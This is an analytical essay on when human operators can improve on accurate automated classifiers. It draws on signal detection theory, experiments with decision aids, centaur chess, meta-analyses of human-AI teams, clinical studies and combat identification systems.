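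Amin and colleagues recommend training machines to predict what people miss instead of what people already know. A developer who followed this advice would give up some of the accuracy the machine could have had alone, unless the machine could learn both.

### A shrinking gain but a steady share of the errors

With independent evidence, the gain falls from 8 points to 0.06, but the share of the machine's errors that the human removes hardly changes. An observer's error rate is the area of a bell curve more than d′/2 standard deviations from its centre. For large d′, this area is approximately

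exp(−d′²/8) / [(d′/2)·√(2π)]

The team's squared sensitivity is d′_M² + d′_H². Dividing the team's error rate by the machine's therefore leaves exp(−d′_H²/8), multiplied by d′_M/√(d′_M² + d′_H²). This last factor approaches 1 as the machine improves, so the share of errors removed approaches

1 − exp(−d′_H²/8)

This is 12% for a human with a d′ of 1, 39% for a d′ of 2 and 68% for a d′ of 3.

Which figure matters depends on what an error costs compared with a review. If a person has to look at every case, the cost of their time stays the same while the number of errors they prevent falls as the machine improves. The ideal operator prevents one error in every 12 or 13 cases when the machine's d′ is 2, but only about one in every 1,800 when it is 6. At that rate, paying someone to review sorted email would not be worthwhile.

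The share of errors removed matters more when each error does so much harm that the effort of reviewing hardly counts. A system that labels 10 million objects a year with a d′ of 6 makes about 13,500 errors, and the ideal operator would prevent about 5,700 of them. If each error were an attack on an airliner, it would be misleading to describe this as a gain of 0.06 percentage points in accuracy.

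But the steady share depends on assumptions that are hard to check. It requires independent evidence, and if the evidence is correlated at ρ = 0.3, the share falls below 1%. It also depends on the extreme tails of the bell curves. When a classifier is wrong once in 740 cases, many of its errors may come from broken sensors or deliberate deception, which the curves don't describe. A human might be better at recognising those than the formula implies, or might be fooled in the same way.

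### When the machine gives only a yes or no

The figures above also assume that the operator can see how strong the machine's evidence is, but many alarms only sound or stay silent. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated how much a person could gain from combining their own evidence with such an aid.

If the operator's and the aid's evidence both follow bell curves of equal width and are uncorrelated once the true class is fixed, an ideal operator uses two criteria, a lower one after an alarm and a higher one when there is no alarm. The gap between them, measured as a change in the odds required, depends only on the aid's reliability.

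In one of their examples, the operator and the aid each have a d′ of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Measured from the midpoint between the curves, the operator's criterion is −0.69 without the aid. It falls to −1.32 after an alarm and rises to 0.31 after silence, so evidence at the midpoint would count as a signal after an alarm but not after silence.

For each pair of sensitivities, Meyer and Kuchar worked out the operator's best criteria, converted the resulting hit and false-alarm rates into a single d′ for the team, and varied the aid's own criterion until that d′ was as high as possible. They then fitted a formula to the results:

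team sensitivity ≈ √(d′_H² + d′_M² − 0.3·d′_H·d′_M)

Without the last term, this would be the pooling formula for independent evidence. The 0.3 term represents the information lost when the aid reduces its evidence to yes or no. It comes from fitting a curve and does not represent a correlation of 0.3. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement that works through the same calculation, states that the approximation assumes an aid whose criterion maximises the team's performance, so an alarm tuned to work alone may do worse.

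A human and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together, or 1.41 if the aid reports the strength of its evidence. If the aid's d′ rises to 2 and the human's stays at 1, the pair reaches 2.06, so the gain over the better partner drops from about 0.3 to 0.06. Gains are largest when the two sensitivities are similar, because each partner's evidence can then often outweigh the other's. When one partner is much better, the other's evidence seldom changes the decision.

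The formula only summarizes computed values, and it is wrong when the human and the aid differ greatly in sensitivity. When the aid is more than about 3.3 times as sensitive as the human, the formula gives a lower d′ for the team than for the aid alone. The best combination can't be worse than the aid, because the operator could always accept the aid's answer.

If the human with a d′ of 2 sees only the machine's label, and not its confidence, they can remove 39% of the machine's errors at d′_M = 2, 10% at d′_M = 4, and 0.4% at d′_M = 6. These figures assume that the classes are equally common, the aid is neutral, and the human's evidence is fully independent of the machine's. Hiding the machine's confidence therefore reduces the share of errors the human can remove about as much as an evidence correlation of 0.3 would.

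Overriding loses value because the operator can't tell the doubtful labels from the safe ones, so they have to demand the same odds against every label before overriding it. At d′_M = 4 those odds are 43 to 1, and a human with a d′ of 2 has evidence that strong on only 19% of the machine's errors. At d′_M = 6 the odds are 740 to 1, and the same human has strong enough evidence on only 1% of the errors. An organisation that wants operators to stay useful alongside a very accurate classifier therefore has a good reason to show them the classifier's confidence, provided that this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

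Meyer and Kuchar also varied how far the operator moves the criterion in response to the aid. When the aid is three times as sensitive as the human, an operator who moves the criterion too little does worse than the aid alone. Only a narrow range of adjustments lets the pair do better than either alone, and the possible gain is small. When the sensitivities are similar, misjudging the aid does much less harm.

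### Chess players and their engines

Chess offers a long record of people overruling a machine as it improved, although choosing a move is not classification. In "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, people could use chess programs, called engines, but had the final say over each move. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, judged the quality of the moves with a later engine and converted it into ratings. In three of the tournament finals, players with engines rated about 3106, compared with 2985 for leading engines playing alone in the same period. A player with that lead would be expected to score about two thirds of the points in a match.

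By 2013, engines alone had reached a rating of 3083, and Regan and colleagues concluded that the human advantage had not lasted. Their data show that the 2013 engines had roughly caught up with the human-computer teams of 2005–2008. But no comparable freestyle tournament took place in 2013, so the data don't show whether a person could still improve on an engine from that year.

The earlier advantage also depends on the measure. When Regan and colleagues ignored everything after move 60, the engines' rating rose to 3056 and the teams' lead halved. A larger comparison, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, measured how often players chose the analysing engine's preferred move. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the period's 100 best performances by that measure, but their average error per move was slightly higher than the computers'.

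Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, reproduced the shrinking gain in simulation. They paired Maia, a network trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that had learned by playing itself. When the two preferred different moves, a third program chose between them. With equally strong partners, the better one scored 0.40 points per game alone, and the pair scored up to 0.50 when a strong engine chose between their moves. The pair scored 0.54 when the choice was made by a program trained to recognise which partner to trust.

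Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions. In the two most unequal pairings, neither way of choosing beat Leela alone. But a chooser that could simulate how the game would continue against that particular opponent still made the pair much stronger than Leela alone. It chose Maia's moves sparingly, which suggests that the weaker player contributed through a few important decisions that were hard to identify.

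People can also become useful by choosing and managing the machine. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players in ordinary chess tournaments, tournaments with engines, and tournaments in which engines played alone after people had selected and tuned them. Once engines took part, success was predicted by skill at choosing and managing them, and no longer by skill at chess. The two skills were unrelated or even negatively related.

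*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, describes human intervention as an "asymmetric error channel" once the machine is far better at choosing moves. The person then has few chances to improve a move and many to spoil one. By analogy, a radar operator's remaining skill would be deciding which classifier to use and when to distrust its sensors, rather than overruling single labels.

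### How much does the operator still decide?

As the machine improves, an ideal operator can add less accuracy and has less influence over the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures this influence for an imagined autonomous weapon. The weapon detects objects, classifies each as a target or non-target, and carries out the attack, but a human can stop any attack or order one that the machine advises against.

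Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure in information theory of how uncertain an outcome is. Write *Y* for the machine's classification and *Z* for whether the weapon finally attacks. The human's share of responsibility is

H(*Z* | *Y*)/H(*Z*)

The human's share is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will attack that remains for someone who knows the machine's classification, divided by the uncertainty for someone who doesn't. It is 0 if the operator always follows the machine and 1 if the operator's decisions have no relation to the machine's classification.

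Douer and Meyer assume that the human and the machine have independent evidence that follows bell curves, and that they agree on how bad each kind of error is. They also assume that the human is perfectly rational and knows exactly how reliable the machine is. In the main example, one object in five is a target.

| Relative sensitivity | Human's share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Machine less than a third as sensitive as the human | Almost 100% |
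| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| Machine more than twice as sensitive | Below 20% |
| Machine more than three times as sensitive | Almost 0 |

A rational operator of the most sensitive machine has full authority to overrule it but almost never does. Douer and Meyer argue that a rule requiring a human in the loop can therefore leave that person legally responsible for outcomes they barely affected. The result is the same whether the human must approve each attack or can only intervene to stop it. However, the model leaves out time pressure, which might well make the two arrangements differ in practice.

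This measure describes the human's influence on outcomes, not their effect on accuracy. An operator who decides by tossing a coin would score 100% but get half of all decisions wrong. An ideal operator who sees the confidence of a machine with a d′ of 6 would score about 1%, yet would remove 42% of the machine's errors if the evidence were independent. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the human is useless, and raising the score doesn't in itself make the weapon more accurate.

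### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The operator doesn't have to review every case. If the machine sends the operator only its low-confidence cases, it will be less accurate on those than it is overall. If it is 85% accurate on them, *r*/*f* only has to exceed 85/15, or about 5.7, for overriding to improve accuracy, however accurate the machine is on everything else.

Suppose a classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 objects correctly and flags 400 for review, of which 340 are correct and 60 are wrong. An operator who repairs *r* = 60% of errors and spoils *f* = 2% of correct labels would fix 36 of the flagged errors and spoil about seven correct labels, raising overall accuracy from 99% to 99.3%. Reviewing only the flagged objects also takes 4% of the work of reviewing all 10,000. If the same operator reviewed everything, they would fix 60 errors but spoil 198 correct labels, and accuracy would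 fall to 97.6%.

The 40 errors among the unflagged objects stay uncorrected, so accuracy can't exceed 99.6%. As the classifier improves, its designers can keep the required ratio at 5.7 by flagging fewer cases, but the number of errors left to correct still falls.

Selective review also depends on the machine having lower confidence when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* points out that models' confidence does not match their accuracy in some domains. Where confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones, reviewing the least confident cases is no better than reviewing a random sample.

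The operator must also be accurate enough on the flagged cases. A human who is right on 84% of them, and who overrides whenever they disagree, has a ratio of 84/16, or 5.3, which is just below the required ratio. If objects that confuse the machine also confuse people, the human's ratio will drop along with the required one. Shi and colleagues concluded from their AI safety tasks that none of the methods they tested for combining human and machine judgments could reliably identify when the human's was better.

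I still expect selective review to be the better default for a very accurate classifier, because a fixed habit of overriding does much less damage when people review 400 cases than when they review 10,000. But people also need to check a random sample of unflagged cases, or nobody will notice when the machine becomes confidently wrong.

### When one error is worse than the other

The other reply is that accuracy is the wrong target. Suppose attacking a harmless object is 20 times as bad as missing a hostile one, and the operator can veto attacks. Let *p* be the share of the machine's "hostile" labels that are right. The operator vetoes a share *v* of the mistaken attacks and a share *w* of the justified ones.

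Counting costs in missed targets, the vetoes save 20(1 − *p*)*v* and lose *p*·*w*. They are worthwhile if

*v*/*w* > *p*/[20(1 − *p*)]

If 99% of the "hostile" labels are right, the ratio must exceed about 5. With equal costs, it would have to exceed 99.

For example, of 1,000 attacks the machine proposes, 990 are justified and 10 are mistaken. An operator who vetoes 60% of the mistaken attacks and 6% of the justified ones prevents six mistakes and misses 59 targets. Because each mistake counts as much as 20 missed targets, preventing six is worth missing up to 120. The operator is therefore worth having, even though the vetoes add a net 53 errors and make the system less accurate.

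The same penalties give a rule for each object. Attacking has an expected penalty of 20 times the probability that the object is harmless, and holding fire has an expected penalty equal to the probability that it is hostile. The operator should therefore veto an attack whenever the probability that the object is hostile, based on all the information the operator and the machine have, is below 20/21, or 95.2%. Meyer and Kuchar, and Douer and Meyer, use this kind of rule to set the criterion, by multiplying the odds that there is no target by the ratio of the two penalties.

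Part of this apparent case for a veto is a case for adjusting the machine instead. If only 95% of its "hostile" labels are right, the formula gives a required ratio of 0.95, so even vetoing attacks at random would reduce the total cost. But a machine with labels that unreliable shouldn't propose all those attacks. Its designers can build the costs into its criterion, so that it proposes an attack only when the estimated probability that the target is hostile exceeds 95.2%. The operator's veto then helps only if it uses evidence the machine lacks, as before.

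The veto remains more useful if the designers and the operator disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Douer and Meyer found that when the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, the human's share of responsibility rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if their criteria differ by a factor of more than ten. A rational operator who cares much more about civilian deaths than the designers did should overrule even a much better classifier fairly often.

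Unequal costs also only delay the effect of a better machine. When 99.9% of the "hostile" labels are right, the required ratio is back up to 50. The same costs raise the ratio the operator needs to override a "harmless" label. If those labels are right 99% of the time, the operator would need a ratio of 1,980 to order an attack. Costs like these may justify letting the operator veto an attack but not order one on an object the machine labels harmless.

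## Do people with the last word reach the accuracy the theory allows?

The dot experiments gave people unusually good conditions for overriding an aid well. The aid's evidence was a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on the correct colour, not an analysis of the image, so its errors were independent of the volunteers' errors. Bartlett and McCarley told the volunteers that the aid was right 93% of the time and showed them after every image whether their own answer was right. With a sensitivity of 2 for the human and 3 for the aid, the best use of both would give 96.4% accuracy. The volunteers reached about 90% with the aid, six points better than they did alone and three points worse than the aid did alone.

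Each pixel in an image had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the two kinds of image looked very similar. The aid's judgment, for example "Orange 2.14", appeared for one second before each image. The number was the distance between the aid's evidence and its criterion, but the volunteers knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. After 100 practice images, each volunteer judged 100 images with the aid and 100 without it.

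Each of the three experiments had 36 people in its analysis. In the first, accuracy rose from 84% without the aid to 90% with it. In the second, the aid named a colour but gave no number, and accuracy rose from 85% to just over 90%. The third experiment restored the number and added a score, with five points for a right answer and minus five for a wrong one. Accuracy again rose from 84% to 90%.

Showing the number therefore brought no credible benefit. The aid raised the volunteers' d′ by 0.48 when it gave the number and by 0.55 when it didn't, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest advantage. The volunteers lost accuracy by ignoring the number. A volunteer who relied on their own judgment only when the number was below 0.56, on about 15% of images, would have been right 95.6% of the time.

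### Seven ways to combine two opinions

Bartlett and McCarley compared the volunteers with seven simple rules for combining a human's judgment with an aid's. The table gives the accuracy of each rule for sensitivities of 2 and 3.

| Rule | What the human does | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds the two amounts of evidence, weighting each by its source's sensitivity | 96.4% |
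| Uniform weighting | Adds the two amounts of evidence with equal weights | 96.1% |
| Contingent criterion | Uses only the aid's answer, and demands the ideal amount of extra evidence before contradicting it | 94.9% |
| Better one decides | Always accepts the answer of the more sensitive partner | 93.3% |
| Probability matching | Accepts the aid's answer in a random 93% of disagreements | 92.7% |
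| Either says orange | Answers "orange" if either partner does | 88.7% |
| Coin flip | Accepts the aid's answer in a random half of disagreements | 88.7% |

A person needs the aid's number to use the first two rules, but only its answer to use the other five. Bartlett and McCarley scored the rules on sensitivity instead of accuracy, which favours the "either says orange" rule. Its d′ is about 3.1, but it loses accuracy because it produces too many "orange" answers.

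They calculated the d′ each rule would have achieved given each volunteer's unaided sensitivity. Across all three experiments, optimal weighting predicted a d′ 1.00 higher than the volunteers achieved, the contingent criterion 0.69 higher, and "better one decides" 0.29 higher. Probability matching came closest, at 0.11 too high, while coin flip was 0.27 too low. So the volunteers would have been more accurate if they had ignored the images and copied the aid.

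People with the last word were about as accurate as someone who overrides the aid in a random third of disagreements. But they contradicted the aid much more often than probability matching predicts, so they must have chosen their overrides with some skill to reach a similar sensitivity.

Changing how the aid presents its judgment doesn't seem to help. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, found that the format made no difference to how people depended on the aid. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people combined their judgments substantially more efficiently than individuals combined theirs with an aid whose d′ was 3, even though the aid stated how certain it was.

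### Moving the criterion too little

The volunteers shifted their criterion in favour of the aid's answer, but only by about 0.57 standard deviations on average, when the ideal shift for these volunteers was 1.19.

For a person with a d′ of 2, the ideal shift in the criterion is 1.32. If they shift it by only 0.57, they override 67% of the aid's errors and 5.8% of its correct answers. With the ideal shift, they would override 38% of the errors and 1.0% of the correct answers. The smaller shift corrects more errors but gives lower accuracy, 92.4% compared with 94.9%.

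The volunteers' actual accuracy was even lower, probably because some of them were worse at telling the colours apart. With the same shift of 0.57, someone with a d′ of 1 would be 83% accurate, ten percentage points below the aid.

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, call an operator's criterion sluggish when it shifts too little in response to the aid. For someone with a d′ of 2, a shift of 0.57 would be ideal if the aid were right 76% of the time. The volunteers had been told that their aid was right 93% of the time, but in effect they treated it as if it were right 76% of the time.

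Shifting the criterion too little does little harm when the aid is weak, because a weak aid deserves little weight. The table shows the results for a person with a d′ of 2 who shifts the criterion by 0.57 regardless of the aid's quality. It assumes that the person's evidence and the aid's are independent and that the aid gives only its answer.

| Accuracy of the aid alone | Ideal shift | Team accuracy with the ideal shift | Team accuracy with a shift of 0.57 |
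|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 84.6% | 83.2% |
| 85% | 0.87 | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| 93% | 1.32 | 94.9% | 92.4% |
| 96% | 1.59 | 96.7% | 93.1% |

Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people automated aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's sensitivity. Yet people used the 60% aid almost as well as possible, and fell further short of the best possible use as the aids became more reliable.

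In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had 127 participants do a detection task with and without an aid, and varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid between participants. They compared participants' performance with that of the contingent-criterion rule, calculated using the method in *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*. Participants fell short of the rule in every condition, especially with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task, and lost a substantial amount of accuracy as a result.

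The ideal shift in a person's criterion is the natural logarithm of the aid's odds of being right, divided by the person's own d′. A better aid raises those odds and a harder task lowers d′, so both call for a larger shift. With an aid that is right 93% of the time, a person with a d′ of 2 should shift the criterion by 1.3, and a person with a d′ of 1 should shift it by 2.6. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues conclude that people don't increase their reliance on the aid enough when the aid improves or the task gets harder.

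People do adjust somewhat to an aid's accuracy. In *Automated decision aids*, an aid that was right 95% of the time influenced people's choices more than one that was right 75% of the time, and people trusted it more. They also took longer to answer correctly when the aid had just given a wrong answer than on similar decisions without an aid.

### Screening bags

Researchers have repeated the coloured-dot test with X-rays of luggage, which are more like the images people judge at work. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, had people look for a knife with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The results came closest to the coin-flip rule, the least efficient they considered, so people used the aid even less well than in the dot task. In three experiments, the researchers varied when the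 aid's answer appeared, how certain people were about what to look for, and how common knives were. None of these changes made much difference.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, got more mixed results in a simulation of a subway checkpoint. Eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images for knives, guns, scissors and cutters, which appeared in 30% of the bags. The students worked with an aid that was right 70% of the time for six of them, 80% for another six and 90% for the other six. Each student judged 100 bags with an aid that showed only "Danger" or "Safe", and 100 with an aid that could also show "Warning" or "Possible safe" when it was less confident.

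With the two-message alarm, the students' d′ was higher than the aid's by about 70%, 41% and 11% as the aid's reliability rose. With the four-message alarm, which gave them more information, students using the most reliable aid (90%) did worse than the aid alone, with a d′ of 1.87 compared with 2.56.

The extra messages should have helped, because they marked the bags on which the aid was less reliable. Out of every 100 bags, the 90% aid gave a doubtful message for 16 and was right on 10 of them, while it was right on 80 of the other 84. Zhou suggests that the extra messages confused the students and gave them more opportunities for error. Another possible reason is that the bags with doubtful messages were also harder for people to search. If so, the students' judgment was probably least reliable on the same bags as the aid's. In the dot task, the aid's doubt was unrelated to the difficulty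 of the image.

The gains with the two-message alarm are less impressive than they look. Zhou did not test the students without an aid, but estimates that most would have had a d′ of about 2. With the 70% aid, the students reached only about 1.8, so they might have done better alone. With the 80% and 90% aids, they reached about 2.4 and 2.8, which would be better than either the students or the aid alone and close to the ideal for an aid of this kind.

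However, Zhou excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, although accuracy relative to the aid is the outcome that matters here. The aid also drew a red rectangle around any item it flagged as suspicious, so it helped the students search as well as giving them a second opinion. With six students in each group, the gains justify little more than running a larger experiment.

### Shifting or switching?

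Another possible explanation of the dot results, besides a sluggish criterion, is that the volunteers switched between accepting the aid's answer outright on some images and ignoring it on others. Someone who switches this way overrides the aid as often when they are nearly guessing as when they are sure, whereas someone with a sluggish criterion overrides mainly when their own evidence is strong, but requires less evidence than they should.

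Bartlett and McCarley fitted both models to all the volunteers' answers, and the two fitted almost equally well. The switching model fitted only if people's rates of accepting the aid's answer in a disagreement were spread evenly from almost never to nearly always. The sluggish-criterion model needed only one tendency, which nearly everyone shared. Bartlett and McCarley prefer it for that reason, and because people in other detection tasks also adjust their criterion too little when targets become more common or the rewards change.

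They suggest settling the question by varying the difficulty of the images, since only a person with a sluggish criterion would override more on easy images. Modelling in *Automated decision aids* gives some support to the view that people blend the two sources. It suggests that people added a 95% aid's answer directly to the evidence they were gathering, but treated a 75% aid more as an adviser.

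To improve the team, people who switch at random need to learn to use their own confidence, while people with a sluggish criterion already use it but need to require more confidence before they override the classifier.

### Looking for errors that hardly ever happen

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Someone who checks a good classifier is searching for its errors, which are rare.

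Some of these misses are not mistakes, since an ideal operator also overrides less as errors become rarer. But people who have found no errors for a long time may search less carefully, which lowers the correct-override rate without any benefit.

Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, tested whether an aid that points out rare targets can offset the effect of their rarity. People made quick judgments of the length of a bar, over at least 800 trials each. The aid improved their sensitivity, which could offset some of the effect, but they worked less efficiently in terms of speed.

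In a review printed with the manuscript, McCarley pointed out that if targets are rare enough, even a very sensitive alarm is usually wrong when it sounds. Suppose one object in 100 is hostile, and a classifier labels 93% of hostile objects and 93% of harmless ones correctly. Out of 10,000 objects, it labels 786 hostile, but only 93 of those are. It labels the other 9,214 harmless, and seven of those are hostile.

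Most "hostile" labels are wrong, so overriding them is often right and the operator gets plenty of practice. But only about one "harmless" label in 1,300 is wrong, so an operator could work for days without seeing one of these errors. A single correct-override rate would hide this difference, because nearly all the errors the operator catches would be false alarms.

Direct evidence that rarity makes people worse at using an aid is weak. When Boskemper and colleagues varied how often knives appeared, people remained about as inefficient at using the aid. Rarity also cannot explain the dot results, because the volunteers' main problem was overriding too many correct answers.

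### Results from many experiments

The studies discussed so far used simple tasks, and most participants were students. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks from medical diagnosis to writing. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

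Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, the teams did better than the human alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever partner was better alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27 on tasks in which people chose between fixed options, such as classification.

The average combines two opposite results. The team beat both partners by 0.46 when the human was better alone, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

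One research group ran experiments on different tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. On hotel reviews that might be fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is plausible for the hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance and had little basis for overruling the AI.

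But a sluggish criterion would produce the same split even if people's judgment of their own reliability never changed. The person in the earlier example, who has a d′ of 2 and always moves the criterion by 0.57, is right 84% of the time alone. With an independent aid that is between 64% and 92% accurate, they do better than either they or the aid would alone. With a more accurate aid, they do worse than the aid alone, although their own skill hasn't changed.

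The split comes from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them could also contribute. But as Vaccaro and colleagues note, it rules out the idea that people merely average their own performance with the AI's or override it at random. In either case, the team's performance would always fall between the two partners' and could never exceed that of the better one.

Newer experiments don't clearly show that teams have improved. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if we count only the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest improvement. But the 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues found an average loss of 0.35 against the better partner. Leaving out eight outliers among the 54 experiments reduced this to 0.20.

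*Confirmation bias* also describes an experiment on cases unlike those the AI had learned from, where we might expect people to contribute most. The human-AI team did not beat the AI alone on any of the three tasks.

### Teams that beat both partners

The published counts from the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed give the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision for each case, so we can look more closely at what successful teams do differently. The first three rows of the table are the studies in which doctors using the AI were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone.

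| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctors' first answer right when the AI was wrong | Doctors kept a wrong first answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 78% | 19% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 52% | 23% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 66% |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 46% | 66% |
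| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 73% | 84% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 57% | 63% |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 33% | 59% |

The doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI in all three successes and less accurate in all four failures. This matches the split in the 2024 meta-analysis.

A team could fail even when the human and the AI made different errors. On knee MRI scans, the radiologists' first answers were right almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%), so the errors were nearly independent. But when the AI was right and a radiologist's first answer was wrong, the radiologist kept the wrong answer 84% of the time. In colorectal endoscopy, the errors overlapped much more, yet the team succeeded, partly because the doctors usually gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right.

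In the four failures, doctors overrode the AI too often, as the volunteers in the dot task did. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer in 59% to 84% of cases. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer in only 9% to 15% of cases. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, but they suggest the opposite of the "dominance trap" the researchers describe, in which a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

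The spinal X-rays produced the largest gain, nine points over the doctors alone. The doctors' errors there were almost exactly independent of the AI's, the two were about equally accurate, and the doctors accepted most of the AI's corrections. The theory predicts the largest gains under these conditions. But there were only 288 decisions. In ten of them, the final answer was right even though the doctor's first answer and the AI's were both wrong, so a second look at the image may also have helped.

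The results may also differ because some of the AI tools were simulated. The X-ray and colorectal studies used real tools, while the other five, including all four failures, used simulated ones. Doctors may accept advice more readily from a real tool, or a real tool's advice may be easier to check.

### Can people learn to do better?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that most experiments never gave people a chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical study had a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback.

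The teams with feedback did better than those without it by about 0.34 standard deviations, although the interval just includes zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner by 0.31. Teams with both did better than that partner by 0.30, but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval also includes zero. No study in the collection varied feedback within the same experiment, so the feedback might not have caused the difference.

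Feedback is not enough for people to reach the accuracy the theory allows. The volunteers in the dot task received it after every image, including 150 images with the aid, and still did worse than the aid alone. They would have needed many more images to learn from experience when to override the aid, because it made only about ten errors in those 150. They would have had to notice how its numbers differed when it was wrong.

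The volunteers in Li and Steyvers's experiment also received feedback after every trial, and they beat their machine whenever its confidence was informative. Their machines were wrong on at least a third of the trials, so they saw dozens of errors. This suggests that learning from experience is harder with a more accurate classifier, because the operator has to be more selective about overriding it but sees fewer errors to learn from.

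Changing the process may work better than training people to override. In the 2026 meta-analysis, human-AI teams did better, compared with the better of the two working alone, when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both comparisons are exploratory, but dividing the work would stop someone with a sluggish criterion from overriding correct answers on the machine's parts of the task.

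## What happened when people could overrule target identification aids?

Friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a 1993 report for the US Congress. Armies have since developed aids to help soldiers tell their own side from the enemy. Many of these aids send out a coded radio or laser signal and wait for a reply, rather than examining the target's appearance.

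Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, describes two such systems that the US Army was developing. In the vehicle version, a gunner who measures the distance to a target with a laser also triggers an encrypted query. Friendly vehicles carry a transponder, a radio that answers such queries automatically. The gunner gets the message "friend" if there is a valid reply and "unknown" if there isn't. In the infantry version, the laser is on the rifle and the transponder is on the helmet.

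A "friend" message deserves more trust than a missing reply. An enemy can produce a false "friend" only by faking the coded reply, which encryption makes difficult. But a target may fail to reply because it is an enemy, a civilian, an ally without a transponder, or an American with a flat battery or a broken antenna.

Suppose a share *p* of the people a soldier might aim at are friendly, and transponders work for a share *s* of those. If nobody fakes a reply,

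P(friendly | "unknown") = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

If transponders work 90% of the time and a third of the people are friendly, about 5% of those identified as "unknown" are friendly. That share rises to 47% if nine tenths of the people are friendly. A soldier surrounded by their own side should therefore be much slower to shoot at an "unknown", even with the same equipment. Soldiers can often be right to overrule "unknown" by holding fire, but overruling "friend" is almost always a mistake.

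### Live ammunition on a firing range

Kogler tested a simulated version of the infantry system on 12 military police soldiers. They fired live ammunition at silhouettes that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. Each scenario had five friendly silhouettes in American camouflage and ten threats in a tiger-stripe pattern. The soldiers pressed a switch on the rifle and heard either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset.

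Each soldier completed nine scenarios, using goggles of three shades with no system, a "100% reliable" system and a "60% reliable" system. Kogler told them beforehand which system they would have. The 60% system recognised three of the five friendly silhouettes and gave "unknown" for the other two and for all ten threats. A soldier who shot at every "unknown" and nothing else would have been right on 13 of the 15 targets, or 87%, so the system was more accurate than its label suggests.

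The table adds up Kogler's counts for all 12 soldiers. The two rows about following the system are calculations.

| | Friendly silhouettes shot, of 180 | Threats not engaged, of 360 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers with no system | 83 | 48 | 75.7% |
| Following the 60% system, always in time | 72 | 0 | 86.7% |
| Following the 60% system, sometimes too slow | 66 | 32 | 81.9% |
| Soldiers with the 60% system | 38 | 44 | 84.8% |
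| Soldiers with the 100% system | 0 | 32 | 94.1% |

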